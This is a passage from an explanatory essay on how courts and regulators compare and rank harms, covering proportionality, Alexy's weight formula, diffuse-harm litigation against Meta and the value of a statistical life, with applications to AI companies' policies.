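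The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. The Texas law in *Paxton* required certain pornographic websites to check that their visitors were adults. A district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. It accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest, but thought the state could encourage parents to install filters instead. An appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three.

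Economic laws face only the lowest level of review, which is easy to pass. In 1955 the justices upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, though they conceded that it might often be a "needless, wasteful requirement". They would have struck down a similar law about books.

This ranking developed long after the constitution was written. In 1905 the same court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours a week, because it interfered with their freedom of contract, and judges abandoned that approach only in the 1930s. The usual justification for the change, which goes back to a 1938 footnote by Justice Harlan Stone, is that voters can repeal a foolish economic law more easily than a law that silences its critics. Like the argument for the economic loss rule in tort, this one is about what courts are suited to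 do, so it doesn't show that losing a livelihood is a smaller harm than losing a chance to speak.

Strong protection for speech can harm identifiable people. Colorado banned "conversion therapy", which aims to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban, as applied to a counselor who only talks to her clients, regulates speech based on viewpoint. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices voted 8–1 to send the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. In the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, a critic argues that a licensed professional's words are part of the treatment, and that no earlier decision had used the First Amendment in this way against a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy.

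Speech rights have also prevailed over efforts to prevent diffuse harms. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it targeted speech for its content and the state had less restrictive options. NetChoice, a technology trade group, reads *Chiles* as a warning to states that want to dictate how AI systems communicate.

### The hijacked airliner

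The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* concerned a law under which the air force could have killed innocent people to save a larger number. Parliament had passed the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. Section 14(3) let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone evidently meant to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else would stop it. Six frequent flyers challenged the law.

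Suppose hijackers are steering an airliner with 150 passengers toward a stadium that holds 50,000 people. If the air force does nothing, the passengers will die within minutes, along with much of the crowd. Shooting the plane down would kill the passengers minutes sooner but save the crowd.

Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The German constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life, but not in a way that violates human dignity, which it treats as its highest value. In the court's view, shooting down the plane would turn the passengers into "mere objects" of a rescue operation for the benefit of others. The judges did not compare the number of people on the plane with the number on the ground.

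They also answered several arguments for the law.

- The passengers would die anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains, and that officials could rarely be sure. A pilots' association had told the judges that a fighter crew can learn little about what is happening on board, so the hijackers' aims usually stay a matter of guesswork until the end.
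- People accept this risk when they board a plane. The court called that a "preposterous fiction".
- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means that the constitution permits.

The first argument is the strongest, and the reply about uncertainty does not fully answer it, because we can imagine a case in which nothing is uncertain. In such a case, the judges' answer depends on dignity. But it isn't obvious that the state uses the passengers as a torturer uses a prisoner, because their presence contributes nothing to the rescue and the air force would fire just as readily at an empty plane. A simpler explanation is that the state would be killing people who threaten nobody, which is a different kind of act from failing to save the crowd. The judgment does not settle the philosophical question of whether that difference can outweigh any number of deaths.

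The court did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave or carried out such an order anyway. It also left open whether citizens might be obliged to give up their lives for the community if an attack aimed to destroy the state and its legal order. That is the only possible exception it mentioned, and it involves a societal harm rather than a larger number of deaths.

The judgment does not bar officials from considering how many people they can save when they choose whom to rescue. A coast guard with one boat may go to the ship with more people on board. In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving similarly ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that programming cars to reduce the overall number of injuries may be justifiable.

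### The proportionality test, step by step

For qualified rights, courts in Germany and much of the world use proportionality, a test of whether a measure's benefits justify the limit it places on a right. In the airliner judgment, the judges also applied this test to a plane carrying only the attackers. Dignity did not rule out shooting at them, since the state would be holding them responsible for their own choices. The court then worked through the proportionality test in four steps.

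1. **Legitimate aim.** The state must pursue a purpose that can justify the interference. Saving lives on the ground qualifies.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must be capable of helping. The judges thought that officials might sometimes know that only attackers were on board and that the wreckage would not hit anyone.
3. **Necessity.** There must be no equally effective option that intrudes less on the right. Airport checks and warning shots come first, but they cannot prevent every attack.
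4. **Balancing.** The interference must not be out of proportion to what it achieves. The attackers would almost certainly die, which is very serious. But they had created the danger and could end it by turning away, and in the court's view this made the interference weigh less. The people below had no such choice.

The provision passed all four steps for such a plane, but the court still struck it down entirely because the constitution did not let the federal parliament give the armed forces this role.

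The second and third steps mostly concern facts. In the fourth, judges must compare harms to different interests, and critics say this step has no method. Jürgen Habermas wrote that such weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively".

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tried to show that balancing has a rational structure. His basic rule is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. A judge grades both sides as light, moderate or serious, which Alexy represents as 1, 2 and 4. The full formula is:

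W(i,j) = (I(i) × W(i) × R(i)) / (I(j) × W(j) × R(j))

Here *i* is the right that the measure restricts and *j* is the competing right or public good. I(i) is how severely the measure interferes with the right, and I(j) is how severely the competing interest would suffer without the measure. W(i) and W(j) are abstract weights, meaning how important each principle is apart from the case. Alexy thinks that many constitutional principles have the same abstract weight, but that life outweighs a general freedom to do as one likes. R(i) and R(j) are how reliable the factual assumptions are, rated 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. The restricted right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure stands if it is below 1.

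García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* describes abstract weight as the priority of one principle over another unless other considerations defeat that priority. It is thus a form of graded protection.

Alexy's main example is a dispute between the satirical magazine *Titanic* and a paraplegic reserve officer. The magazine had called him a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 German marks, and the Federal Constitutional Court had to weigh free expression against his right of personality. It considered the award a serious interference with expression, so I(i) is 4. The first insult belonged to a running joke that gave many people silly birth names, and the court rated the harm as moderate at most. The abstract weights are equal and the facts are certain, so they cancel out:

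4 / 2 = 2

Expression wins, and the officer gets nothing for "born Murderer". The court considered the second insult a serious attack on him:

4 / 4 = 1

This is a draw. The court found no fault in the lower court's balancing and let damages for "cripple" stand.

Reliability can matter more when the competing interest is diffuse. In a case about Germany's cannabis ban, the restriction on liberty was certain, but the court found it only plausible that public health required a criminal ban. Even a serious danger to health then counts for only 4 × ½ = 2. Because the court upheld the ban, it must have treated the loss of liberty as moderate (2) at most, though it never graded that loss. Inferring unstated weights from decisions in this way is useful well beyond constitutional law.

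Alexy does not believe judges can measure harm precisely, and says he uses numbers only to illustrate how balancing works. When each side has only one grade, any rising numbers would give the same winner. Once judges multiply several factors, the choice of numbers can change the result. For example, a court might weigh a serious interference with a right of low abstract weight against a moderate harm to an interest of moderate abstract weight. With Alexy's numbers, the result is (4 × 1) / (2 × 2) = 1, a draw. If the grades are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the result is (3 × 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.75, and the measure stands.

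Alexy doubles the numbers from one grade to the next because he thinks a right should resist more and more strongly as the interference gets worse. On a finer scale with nine grades, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256 with doubling, but only 8 if judges number the grades from 1 to 9 and subtract. His reason supports steeply rising numbers in general, but not doubling in particular. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen, discusses whether the three grades are closer to an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, or a cardinal one, which also shows how far apart the grades are. Multiplication needs a cardinal scale. Thomas Riehm objects that the way Alexy builds the scale is not transparent.

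The formula also has no separate term for breadth, so a judge has to count the number of victims as part of severity, and the three-grade scale for severity stops at "serious". In the hijacked airliner case, killing 150 passengers and losing 50,000 spectators both rate 4. The formula therefore gives a tie, whereas many people would say that the larger number should take priority, and the court said that the state may not shoot the plane down.

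### Do rights have a common measure?

Some critics reject the comparison itself. In "Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?" (2009), the Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that balancing assumes a common scale that does not exist. He thought judges who speak of weight and intensity present a moral disagreement as a measurement and stop asking whether the government has wronged someone.

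Francisco Urbina, in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017), presented the problem as a dilemma. If balancing means measuring which side has more of something, privacy and public safety must both have some amount of the same property, and nobody has identified one. If it means that judges should weigh all the moral reasons, the test is coherent but gives them very little legal guidance. The American judge Antonin Scalia made the first point more bluntly in 1988, when he compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

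Alexy replies that judges can compare an insult with 12,000 marks indirectly, by asking how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution. A scale as crude as light, moderate and serious is enough. Judges may disagree about the grades, but they are answering the same question and can give each other reasons.

This answers the claim that comparison is impossible. In another of his examples, the duty to print health warnings on cigarette packs slightly restricts a tobacco company's freedom to do business, while smoking causes grave illness. No one needs a common unit to see which matters more. A theory that says judges can never make this comparison would be hard to believe.

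The reply is weaker in close cases, where people most want help, because the formula produces a draw when the claims on both sides are serious. It also doesn't explain why the word "cripple" is a serious injury and "born Murderer" only a moderate one. Alexy accepts this, writing that the formula adds nothing directly to the justification of what goes into it. So Urbina's second point largely stands. Judges who use the formula must state their assumptions about severity and evidence separately, which lets others challenge them, but the ranking still comes from the judges.

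*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes the criticism that rights lose the force they should have in law once judges may balance them. Alexy thinks rights can keep this force under balancing. In his view, some attacks on dignity are so extreme that hardly any reason could justify them. But that is weaker protection than the European ban on torture guarantees, and a person in Gäfgen's position would have good reason to prefer the ban.

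### Ranking impacts instead of rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do not rank rights. They are not legally binding, but many company policies follow them. Under the Principles, a company should respect all internationally recognized human rights. If it cannot address every problem at once, it should start with the impacts that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Severity depends on scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (how hard it is to put right). The OECD's guidance on responsible AI uses the same three factors.

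Under the Guiding Principles, the company that has to choose between fixing the address leak and fixing the wrist-breaking robot would probably fix the leak, because it affects far more people and can't be undone, while most broken wrists heal.

The Principles allow a company to consider how many people each harm affects because it is choosing which harm to prevent first, as the coast guard does. Under the commentary, however, a company cannot make up for violating human rights in one place by supporting them in another. An AI company could not excuse a discriminatory hiring tool by pointing to the patients its medical software has helped.

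Judging "scale" still requires a common measure, because anyone who says that a leak is graver than a fracture must compare privacy with bodily health. There is also no formula for combining the factors, and guidance from the UN human rights office says that one factor alone can make an impact severe. Two careful companies could therefore rank the same impacts in opposite orders. The Principles also start from impacts on people's rights, so damage to a court system or an election counts only as far as someone can describe it as an impact on those rights.

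### What a private company can borrow

The European Convention places its duties on states, and the First Amendment restricts only government, so an AI company that tells its model not to write certain things does not violate its users' constitutional right to free speech. These laws still affect companies indirectly. Article 3 of the Convention requires states to protect people from ill-treatment by private individuals too, and German judges consider constitutional rights when deciding private disputes, as they did in the *Titanic* case.

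A refusal by one company's model usually interferes with people less than a state's ban on a kind of speech, because the user can often go elsewhere, whereas breaking the ban can lead to prison. The difference is smaller if a few companies supply nearly everyone, or if they all refuse the same things.

The steps on suitability and necessity are the easiest to borrow because they don't require weighing different harms against each other. When a user wants a stranger's home address to deliver court papers, the company can ask whether refusing would protect the stranger at all, since the address may already be in a public register. It can also ask whether a smaller restriction would do, such as explaining how to hire a professional to deliver the papers. Either answer may settle the case without anyone having to decide how much privacy is worth.

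Absolute bans suit a company best as limits on what its own systems do. It can instruct a model never to help with a particular act, and the model can comply every time, but the company would not have the budget to prevent every instance of that act in the world. It would also have to define the act carefully, because people will argue over what the definition covers, as they have with Article 3.

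An AI company has less reason to copy the American leniency toward economic harm, which depends on voters being able to replace the legislators who cause it, because users cannot vote out the people who write a model's rules. This also makes draws between competing principles a problem. Alexy sees a draw as leaving room for discretion, which affects how courts and elected legislatures divide their powers. Unless a government takes up the matter, a company has no legislature to leave it to, so the company should at least publish the rule it chose and its reasons, and give the people on the losing side a way to challenge it.

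## What does the law do with a harm spread across a whole population?

Katko had lost part of a leg, and the owner of the dock in Duluth had a repair bill. Suppose instead that a popular chatbot gives some users the wrong election date. Nobody is injured, and no voter can show that the result would have been different. Smuha would call this a societal harm because it damages an interest of society at large. If a voter sued, the court would probably dismiss the case before hearing any evidence about the chatbot.

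### Why courts turn such claims away

A plaintiff usually faces three obstacles. The first is standing, the rule about who may bring a claim. In American federal courts, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant's conduct caused and a court could remedy. If every citizen could equally make the same complaint, such as that an official is ignoring the law, judges call it a "generalized grievance" and leave it to voters and legislatures.

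A claim doesn't fail just because many people were harmed. If a factory poisons a city's water, each of the million people who fall ill has standing to sue. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying group's finances, even though millions of other voters lacked the same information. Claims usually fail when the harm is both shared and abstract, and much of the damage that people fear AI will do to elections or public trust seems to be of this kind.

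Causation is the next obstacle. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their own injury, and statistics can show that a product harmed many people without showing which ones. There is a good example in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which decided New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, estimated that 26 percent of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Out of 1,000 such people, that is:

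0.26 × 1,000 = 260

If nothing else distinguishes these 1,000 people, each has roughly a 26 percent chance of being one of the 260 whom social media made depressed, and a civil court requires more than 50 percent. All 1,000 would lose, even though 260 of them have valid claims. Lowering the standard to 25 percent would let all 1,000 win, including the other 740.

The last obstacle is the fear of unlimited liability. In December 1997 part of a wall fell off a Manhattan office tower, and the city closed several blocks of Madison Avenue for about two weeks. A delicatessen that had lost weeks of business sued. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 2001, partly because so many other businesses had lost money in the same way that the judges saw no sensible way to limit liability. The same worry supports the economic loss rule in tort. This is awkward for diffuse harms because a loss that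 spreads more widely is more serious in total, but also gives courts more reason to reject claims for it.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, but the dealer refused to sell to him because a credit report from TransUnion warned that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. His wife bought the car instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of warning.

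A federal law requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and lets consumers claim between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving loss. The jury awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per member.

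In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of the class could not sue over the warnings. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 people to businesses during the seven months that the case covered. The majority held that these people had standing, because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same warning in their files, but the evidence did not show that any business had seen it in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone whose enemy writes an insulting letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. At the reduced award per person, the decision makes this difference:

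8,185 × ($984.22 + $3,936.88) ≈ $40.3 million

1,853 × ($984.22 + $3,936.88) ≈ $9.1 million

The 6,332 consumers also argued that a business might have requested their reports at any time. Kavanaugh replied that a sufficiently serious and imminent risk of future harm can justify an order to stop the conduct, but not damages for harm that never happened. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that TransUnion had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the class in just seven months, and asked how high the risk would have to be. He also thought that Congress had created a right that TransUnion owed to each consumer, and that violating it was enough of an injury to let them sue.

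The 6,332 class members who lost in *TransUnion* were identifiable, and a false terrorism warning is serious, so the case is not about diffuse harm, although people often cite it that way. They lacked standing because TransUnion had not sent the warnings to any third party. The decision therefore matters most for AI harms that are recorded in a database but not yet acted on, such as a false fraud score that no bank has looked up.

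### KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint about Switzerland's climate policy. Four older women and an association of more than 2,000 older women argued that the government was doing too little to cut emissions and that heatwaves are particularly dangerous for women their age.

The court rejected the four women's own complaints without deciding whether Switzerland had wronged them. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, only a "victim" may complain, and nobody may bring a case simply on behalf of the public. Because climate change affects nearly everyone, the judges set an especially strict test for individuals, who must show intense exposure to its effects and a pressing need for protection. The women described how they suffered in the heat, but they did not convince the judges that they had critical medical conditions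 that ordinary precautions could not relieve.

The court let the association bring the complaint because it was lawfully established, worked to protect people from climate change, and could genuinely represent those affected. It did not have to show that any single member would have qualified as a victim. The court then found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a proper limit on its total emissions.

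The court also relaxed the test of causation. Swiss emissions are a tiny share of the world's, so nobody could prove that a stricter policy would have prevented any particular illness. The judges asked instead whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. The association had not asked for damages, so the court did not have to divide a sum among millions of people. It left Switzerland to choose its own measures. An order to fix a policy largely avoids the problem of unlimited liability.

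### Public nuisance and the special-injury rule

American law has an old claim, public nuisance, for harms to everyone. It covers unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the use of a road. New Mexico's courts give the example of a polluted stream. The pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it stops fifty or a hundred landowners from using the water on their land. It becomes one if it closes a public beach or kills the fish that anyone had a right to catch.

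Public officials can sue to end a public nuisance. Private people who want damages must show a "special injury", meaning a harm different in kind from everyone else's. A driver who falls into an illegal trench in the road has a claim, but one who only has to detour around it does not. The delicatessen on Madison Avenue also failed this test, since its neighbors had lost income in the same way.

To have standing in a public nuisance case, private plaintiffs have to show that their harm differs from the public's, while the state has to show that the public as a whole is worse off. The usual remedy is abatement rather than an ordinary tort award. Abatement means ending the nuisance and dealing with the harm it is still causing.

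Critics think lawyers now stretch public nuisance to cover nearly any social problem. Oklahoma's supreme court agreed in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over the opioid crisis. It held that public nuisance did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. New Mexico's case against Meta tested the same question for social media.

### One plaintiff in Los Angeles and a whole state in New Mexico

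In March 2026 two juries reached verdicts against Meta within days of each other. In the Los Angeles case, the plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from the age of nine. She said that their addictive design had contributed to her depression. Meta blamed her difficult home life. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, plus another $3 million in punitive damages. She could show causation because the jurors heard evidence about her own life and did not have to infer it from averages.

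The jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, in breach of the state's consumer protection law. It counted 75,000 violations, based on how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and the law did not require proof that any of these young people had become ill.

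Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on August 6. Meta had argued that its services are private and that the state was merely adding up individual injuries, but Biedscheid found that the harm had spread to public schools, hospitals and the police. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its smoke, an analogy Meta had introduced to limit what he could order. He found that Meta had contributed substantially to the state's youth mental health crisis, which was enough for liability even though poverty, abuse and rival apps had contributed too.

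The evidence on causation is the part of the judgment most open to challenge. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that the studies do not definitively show that social media causes such problems. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and weighed the evidence as a whole. But Ward's figures cover social media in general, so they do not show how much of the harm Meta caused.

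The New Mexico Department of Justice puts the total award at $942 million. It has two parts:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million in penalties

$375 million + $567 million for an abatement fund = $942 million

Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the penalty as punishment for past conduct and the fund as closer to paying for an environmental cleanup. About three quarters of the fund ($420 million) is for treatment, and most of the rest is for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer plan would have treated harms that do not exist yet. He also reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share.

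He also ordered Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram work for users in New Mexico. Among other things, it must:

- limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two platforms
- stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours
- never recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected with
- prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with them.

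Meta said it would appeal. It had not done so by August 26, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*, but it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money in the meantime. The five-year period for the changes also pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

That same day, a federal judge approved a settlement of about $17 billion between Meta and 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Those states had also accused Meta of addicting young people and misrepresenting the risks. The settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

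K.G.M. won a few million dollars, but her verdict did not require either company to redesign anything. New Mexico won far more money and a list of design changes, but the judgment pays nothing directly to any child. A depressed teenager there may get treatment from the fund, but would have to sue, as K.G.M. did, to get compensation.

It is also unclear how diffuse the harm in New Mexico was. Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, argues that social media does its worst harm to a minority of very heavy users, rather than slightly lowering everyone's wellbeing. Lubin was an expert witness for the state, so this is one side's view, but the evidence at trial supports part of it. The most active 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram. If Lubin is right, much of what looks like a small loss spread across a population is many serious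 harms to individuals who are hard to identify.

### The school districts

School districts fall between an individual plaintiff like K.G.M. and a state. They are public bodies, but they sue over their own costs, such as hiring counselors and dealing with disruption in class. In June 2024 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected school districts' claims against the social media companies, largely because the districts' losses derived from injuries to their students. Kuhl later presided over the jury trial in K.G.M.'s case, which concerned a user's own injuries.

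A federal judge in Oakland took a different view later in 2024 and let much of the districts' case proceed. Lawyers chose the claim of Breathitt County, a school district in Kentucky, as a test case for more than 1,600 others, with a trial due in June 2026. The case settled in May for $27.01 million: $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and $2.01 million from Google (Boninger, 2026, *Taken for a Googley Ride*). In November Bloomberg reported that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay all the districts about $3 billion. Shared equally among 1,600 districts, that would be just under $1.9 million each.

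Because Breathitt settled, no jury decided whether a district can recover such costs. Boninger objects mainly to the district's release of Google from future claims arising from its students' use of Google products. The agreement defines those products to include Gemini for Education, an AI system that was never part of the lawsuit. The district thus accepted money for one diffuse harm and gave up its right to sue over others that nobody can yet measure.

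### Which AI harms come with a remedy

Legislatures can remove these obstacles by writing a statute that names who is responsible and what a victim can do. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, looked at how far American states have done this for AI. They studied 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. For North Carolina, which supplied 31 of the documents, they traced how far the state had gone in providing a remedy for each of seven harms. Five of them show the pattern:

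| Harm | Furthest step toward a remedy | Status | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of minors; altered private images | Felony charges, a civil suit and an order to destroy the image | In effect | Individual offender |
| Other deepfakes of individuals | Criminal charges, a civil suit and an order to destroy the image | Proposed | Creator or distributor |
| AI safety incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Proposed | Developer |
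| AI in decisions on welfare benefits | A person makes the final decision; no route for complaints | Advisory | Agency using the system |
| Unequal access to AI; lost jobs | Public programs; no individual right to complain | Advisory | Program owners |

The only remedy in effect covers a harm that someone deliberately inflicts on an identifiable victim. Unequal access has no deliberate offender or identifiable victim, and the state responds to it by providing training and computing resources, which nobody can demand in court.

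The table does not show a simple preference for concrete harms over diffuse ones. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty AI system is as identifiable as the subject of a deepfake, and the agency responsible is identifiable too, yet the state has not created an AI-specific right to challenge the decision. They can still use the ordinary benefits appeal, but may never learn that AI was involved. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore describe the pattern without claiming to explain it. Their detailed findings cover only one state, and they use a single document from each of the other 18.

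### Does the law consider diffuse harms less important?

These failed claims do not show that judges think diffuse harms matter less. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, four women and their association complained to the same judges about the same heatwaves, and only the association won. If the judges had thought the harm was minor, the association should have lost too.

Criminal law also punishes some diffuse harms more heavily than some bodily ones. Under American federal law, counterfeiting money carries up to 20 years in prison, though one forged banknote hardly affects anyone's savings, while simple assault usually carries up to six months. Maximum sentences also reflect how much criminals stand to gain and how hard they are to catch, so they don't measure severity alone. But legislators do not rank every diffuse harm below every bodily one, as they would if bodily safety had lexical priority.

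Penalties for misleading the public can also be very large. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta must pay $25 billion for false statements to the public about privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is more than 26 times the award over children's mental health. But a penalty charged for each violation grows with the number of violations, so the size of an award is as poor a guide to a harm's importance here as it is in private tort cases.

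Biedscheid's judgment is the clearest example of a court taking a harm seriously but declining to act. He found that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms help make the platforms addictive for teenagers, but he restricted none of them. Restrictions might have violated the First Amendment and a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post. They would also have burdened Meta but not its rivals. He wrote that features used across the industry were a matter for legislators or regulators.

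Sometimes he did weigh one harm against another. He refused to restrict encryption on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, because he judged that its benefits for privacy outweighed any risk to adolescents. That is a judgment about importance, so it can inform a ranking of harms, unlike a ruling on standing.

*TransUnion* is the best evidence for the view that judges discount these harms. Congress had let consumers sue for damages over a carelessly prepared credit file, but the majority held that most of the class had suffered no real injury. But the majority's reasoning was partly about who should enforce the law. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, thought this was a job for the government, which answers to voters, and not for uninjured people seeking damages.

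Like the economic loss rule, these limits on courts give an AI company no reason to rate a harm as minor. The company can test two versions of a product on a million users and see that one makes more people miserable, even if it never learns which people. It can redesign its own recommendation system without anyone's permission. Its rivals' behavior affects what a redesign would cost, but not how much harm the current design does.

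The courts' reasons for turning people away may matter little to those affected, though. Leaving a problem to the legislature helps only if the legislature acts, and the two North Carolina bills that contain the table's proposed remedies have not advanced since 2025.

The successful cases also support claims of purely institutional harm less than they seem to. The Swiss case involved people falling ill in the heat, and the New Mexico case involved depressed and exploited children. Neither court had to decide how much a loss of trust in elections matters when nobody falls ill, so the judgments offer little help in weighing the chatbot's wrong election date against a broken wrist.

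## How do regulators compare deaths, money and harms that have no price?

A voter who sues because a chatbot gave them the wrong election date will probably lose, but regulators don't need a plaintiff. They often act before a hazard has hurt anyone, so they estimate how many people it will harm and may never learn who those people are. They can therefore count harms that a court would reject. They also have to compare different kinds of harm, because a rule that saves lives nearly always costs somebody money.

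### What a small risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's total expected costs with its total expected benefits, both measured in money. In 1981 President Reagan ordered American agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). Compliance costs are already in dollars, but analysts have to put a dollar value on the deaths a rule prevents.

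Economists price deaths by looking at how people treat small risks to themselves. Some workers accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, and some car buyers pay extra for a safer model. Suppose such choices show that each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The value of a statistical life is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

$142 / (1/100,000) = $14.2 million

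Together, the 100,000 people would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them this year, though nobody can tell whose.

The $142 is invented, but the result matches the latest figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The value was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department updates it for inflation and income.

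The number is based on what people would pay to avoid a tiny risk of death, and is not the price of a particular person's life. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid such a risk would not agree to be killed for 100,000 times as much. The number also differs from damages, such as the €29,000 that the contractor owed for the widow's death in the German fire example. A regulator deciding whether to require better fire doors asks what people like the widow would have paid beforehand to be safer, which gives a far larger sum.

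The department also prices injuries, as the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains. It values each as a fraction of a life, from 0.003 for a minor injury and 0.047 for a moderate one up to 0.593 for a critical one. These fractions allow a comparison in money between the wrist-breaking robot and the leak of 10,000 home addresses. If a broken wrist is a moderate injury, preventing it is worth:

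0.047 × $14.2 million ≈ $667,000

The leak is then the worse fault if exposing one address does more than about $67 of harm. If the company classes the fracture as minor, the injury counts as $42,600 of harm and the threshold falls to $4.26. The arithmetic is exact, but the threshold changes almost sixteenfold depending on one debatable classification.

### Counting harms that nobody can trace

Suppose a contaminated food ingredient raises the risk of death by one in a million for each of 10 million people. That means ten expected deaths, so removing the ingredient is worth up to $142 million. A cost-benefit analysis counts all ten deaths in full, even though no victim's family could prove causation in court.

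The main real example is fine particulate matter (PM2.5), particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its air quality standard for these particles. It estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026). Spread evenly over 350 million people, 4,500 deaths is a risk of about 1 in 78,000 per person. Even so, preventing deaths from fine particles and ozone accounts for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades.

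The method treats small losses of money spread across many people in the same way. If a billing error takes one dollar from each of 14.2 million people, the total loss counts as much as one expected death. An analyst with a limited budget should then be indifferent between preventing the error and preventing the death, which many people would find hard to accept.

### Harms without a price

Nobody buys or sells dignity or trust in the courts, so analysts can't infer a price from people's choices. They can instead ask people in surveys what they would pay. This works fairly well for a cleaner river, but few people have a settled idea of what a fair election is worth to them in dollars, and some will refuse to answer.

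American agencies follow a White House document called Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023 and the Trump administration reinstated it in February 2025. Under the 2003 version, agencies should put a price on whatever they can and describe the rest.

Describing an unpriced harm can affect a decision. Sunstein (2024), a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, discusses a rule that in practice required rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation put the cost at $546 million to $620 million a year and the priced benefits at only $265 million to $396 million. The department issued the rule anyway, partly because many victims were very young children and some were hit by their own parents, whose suffering afterwards is not included in the standard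 value of a life.

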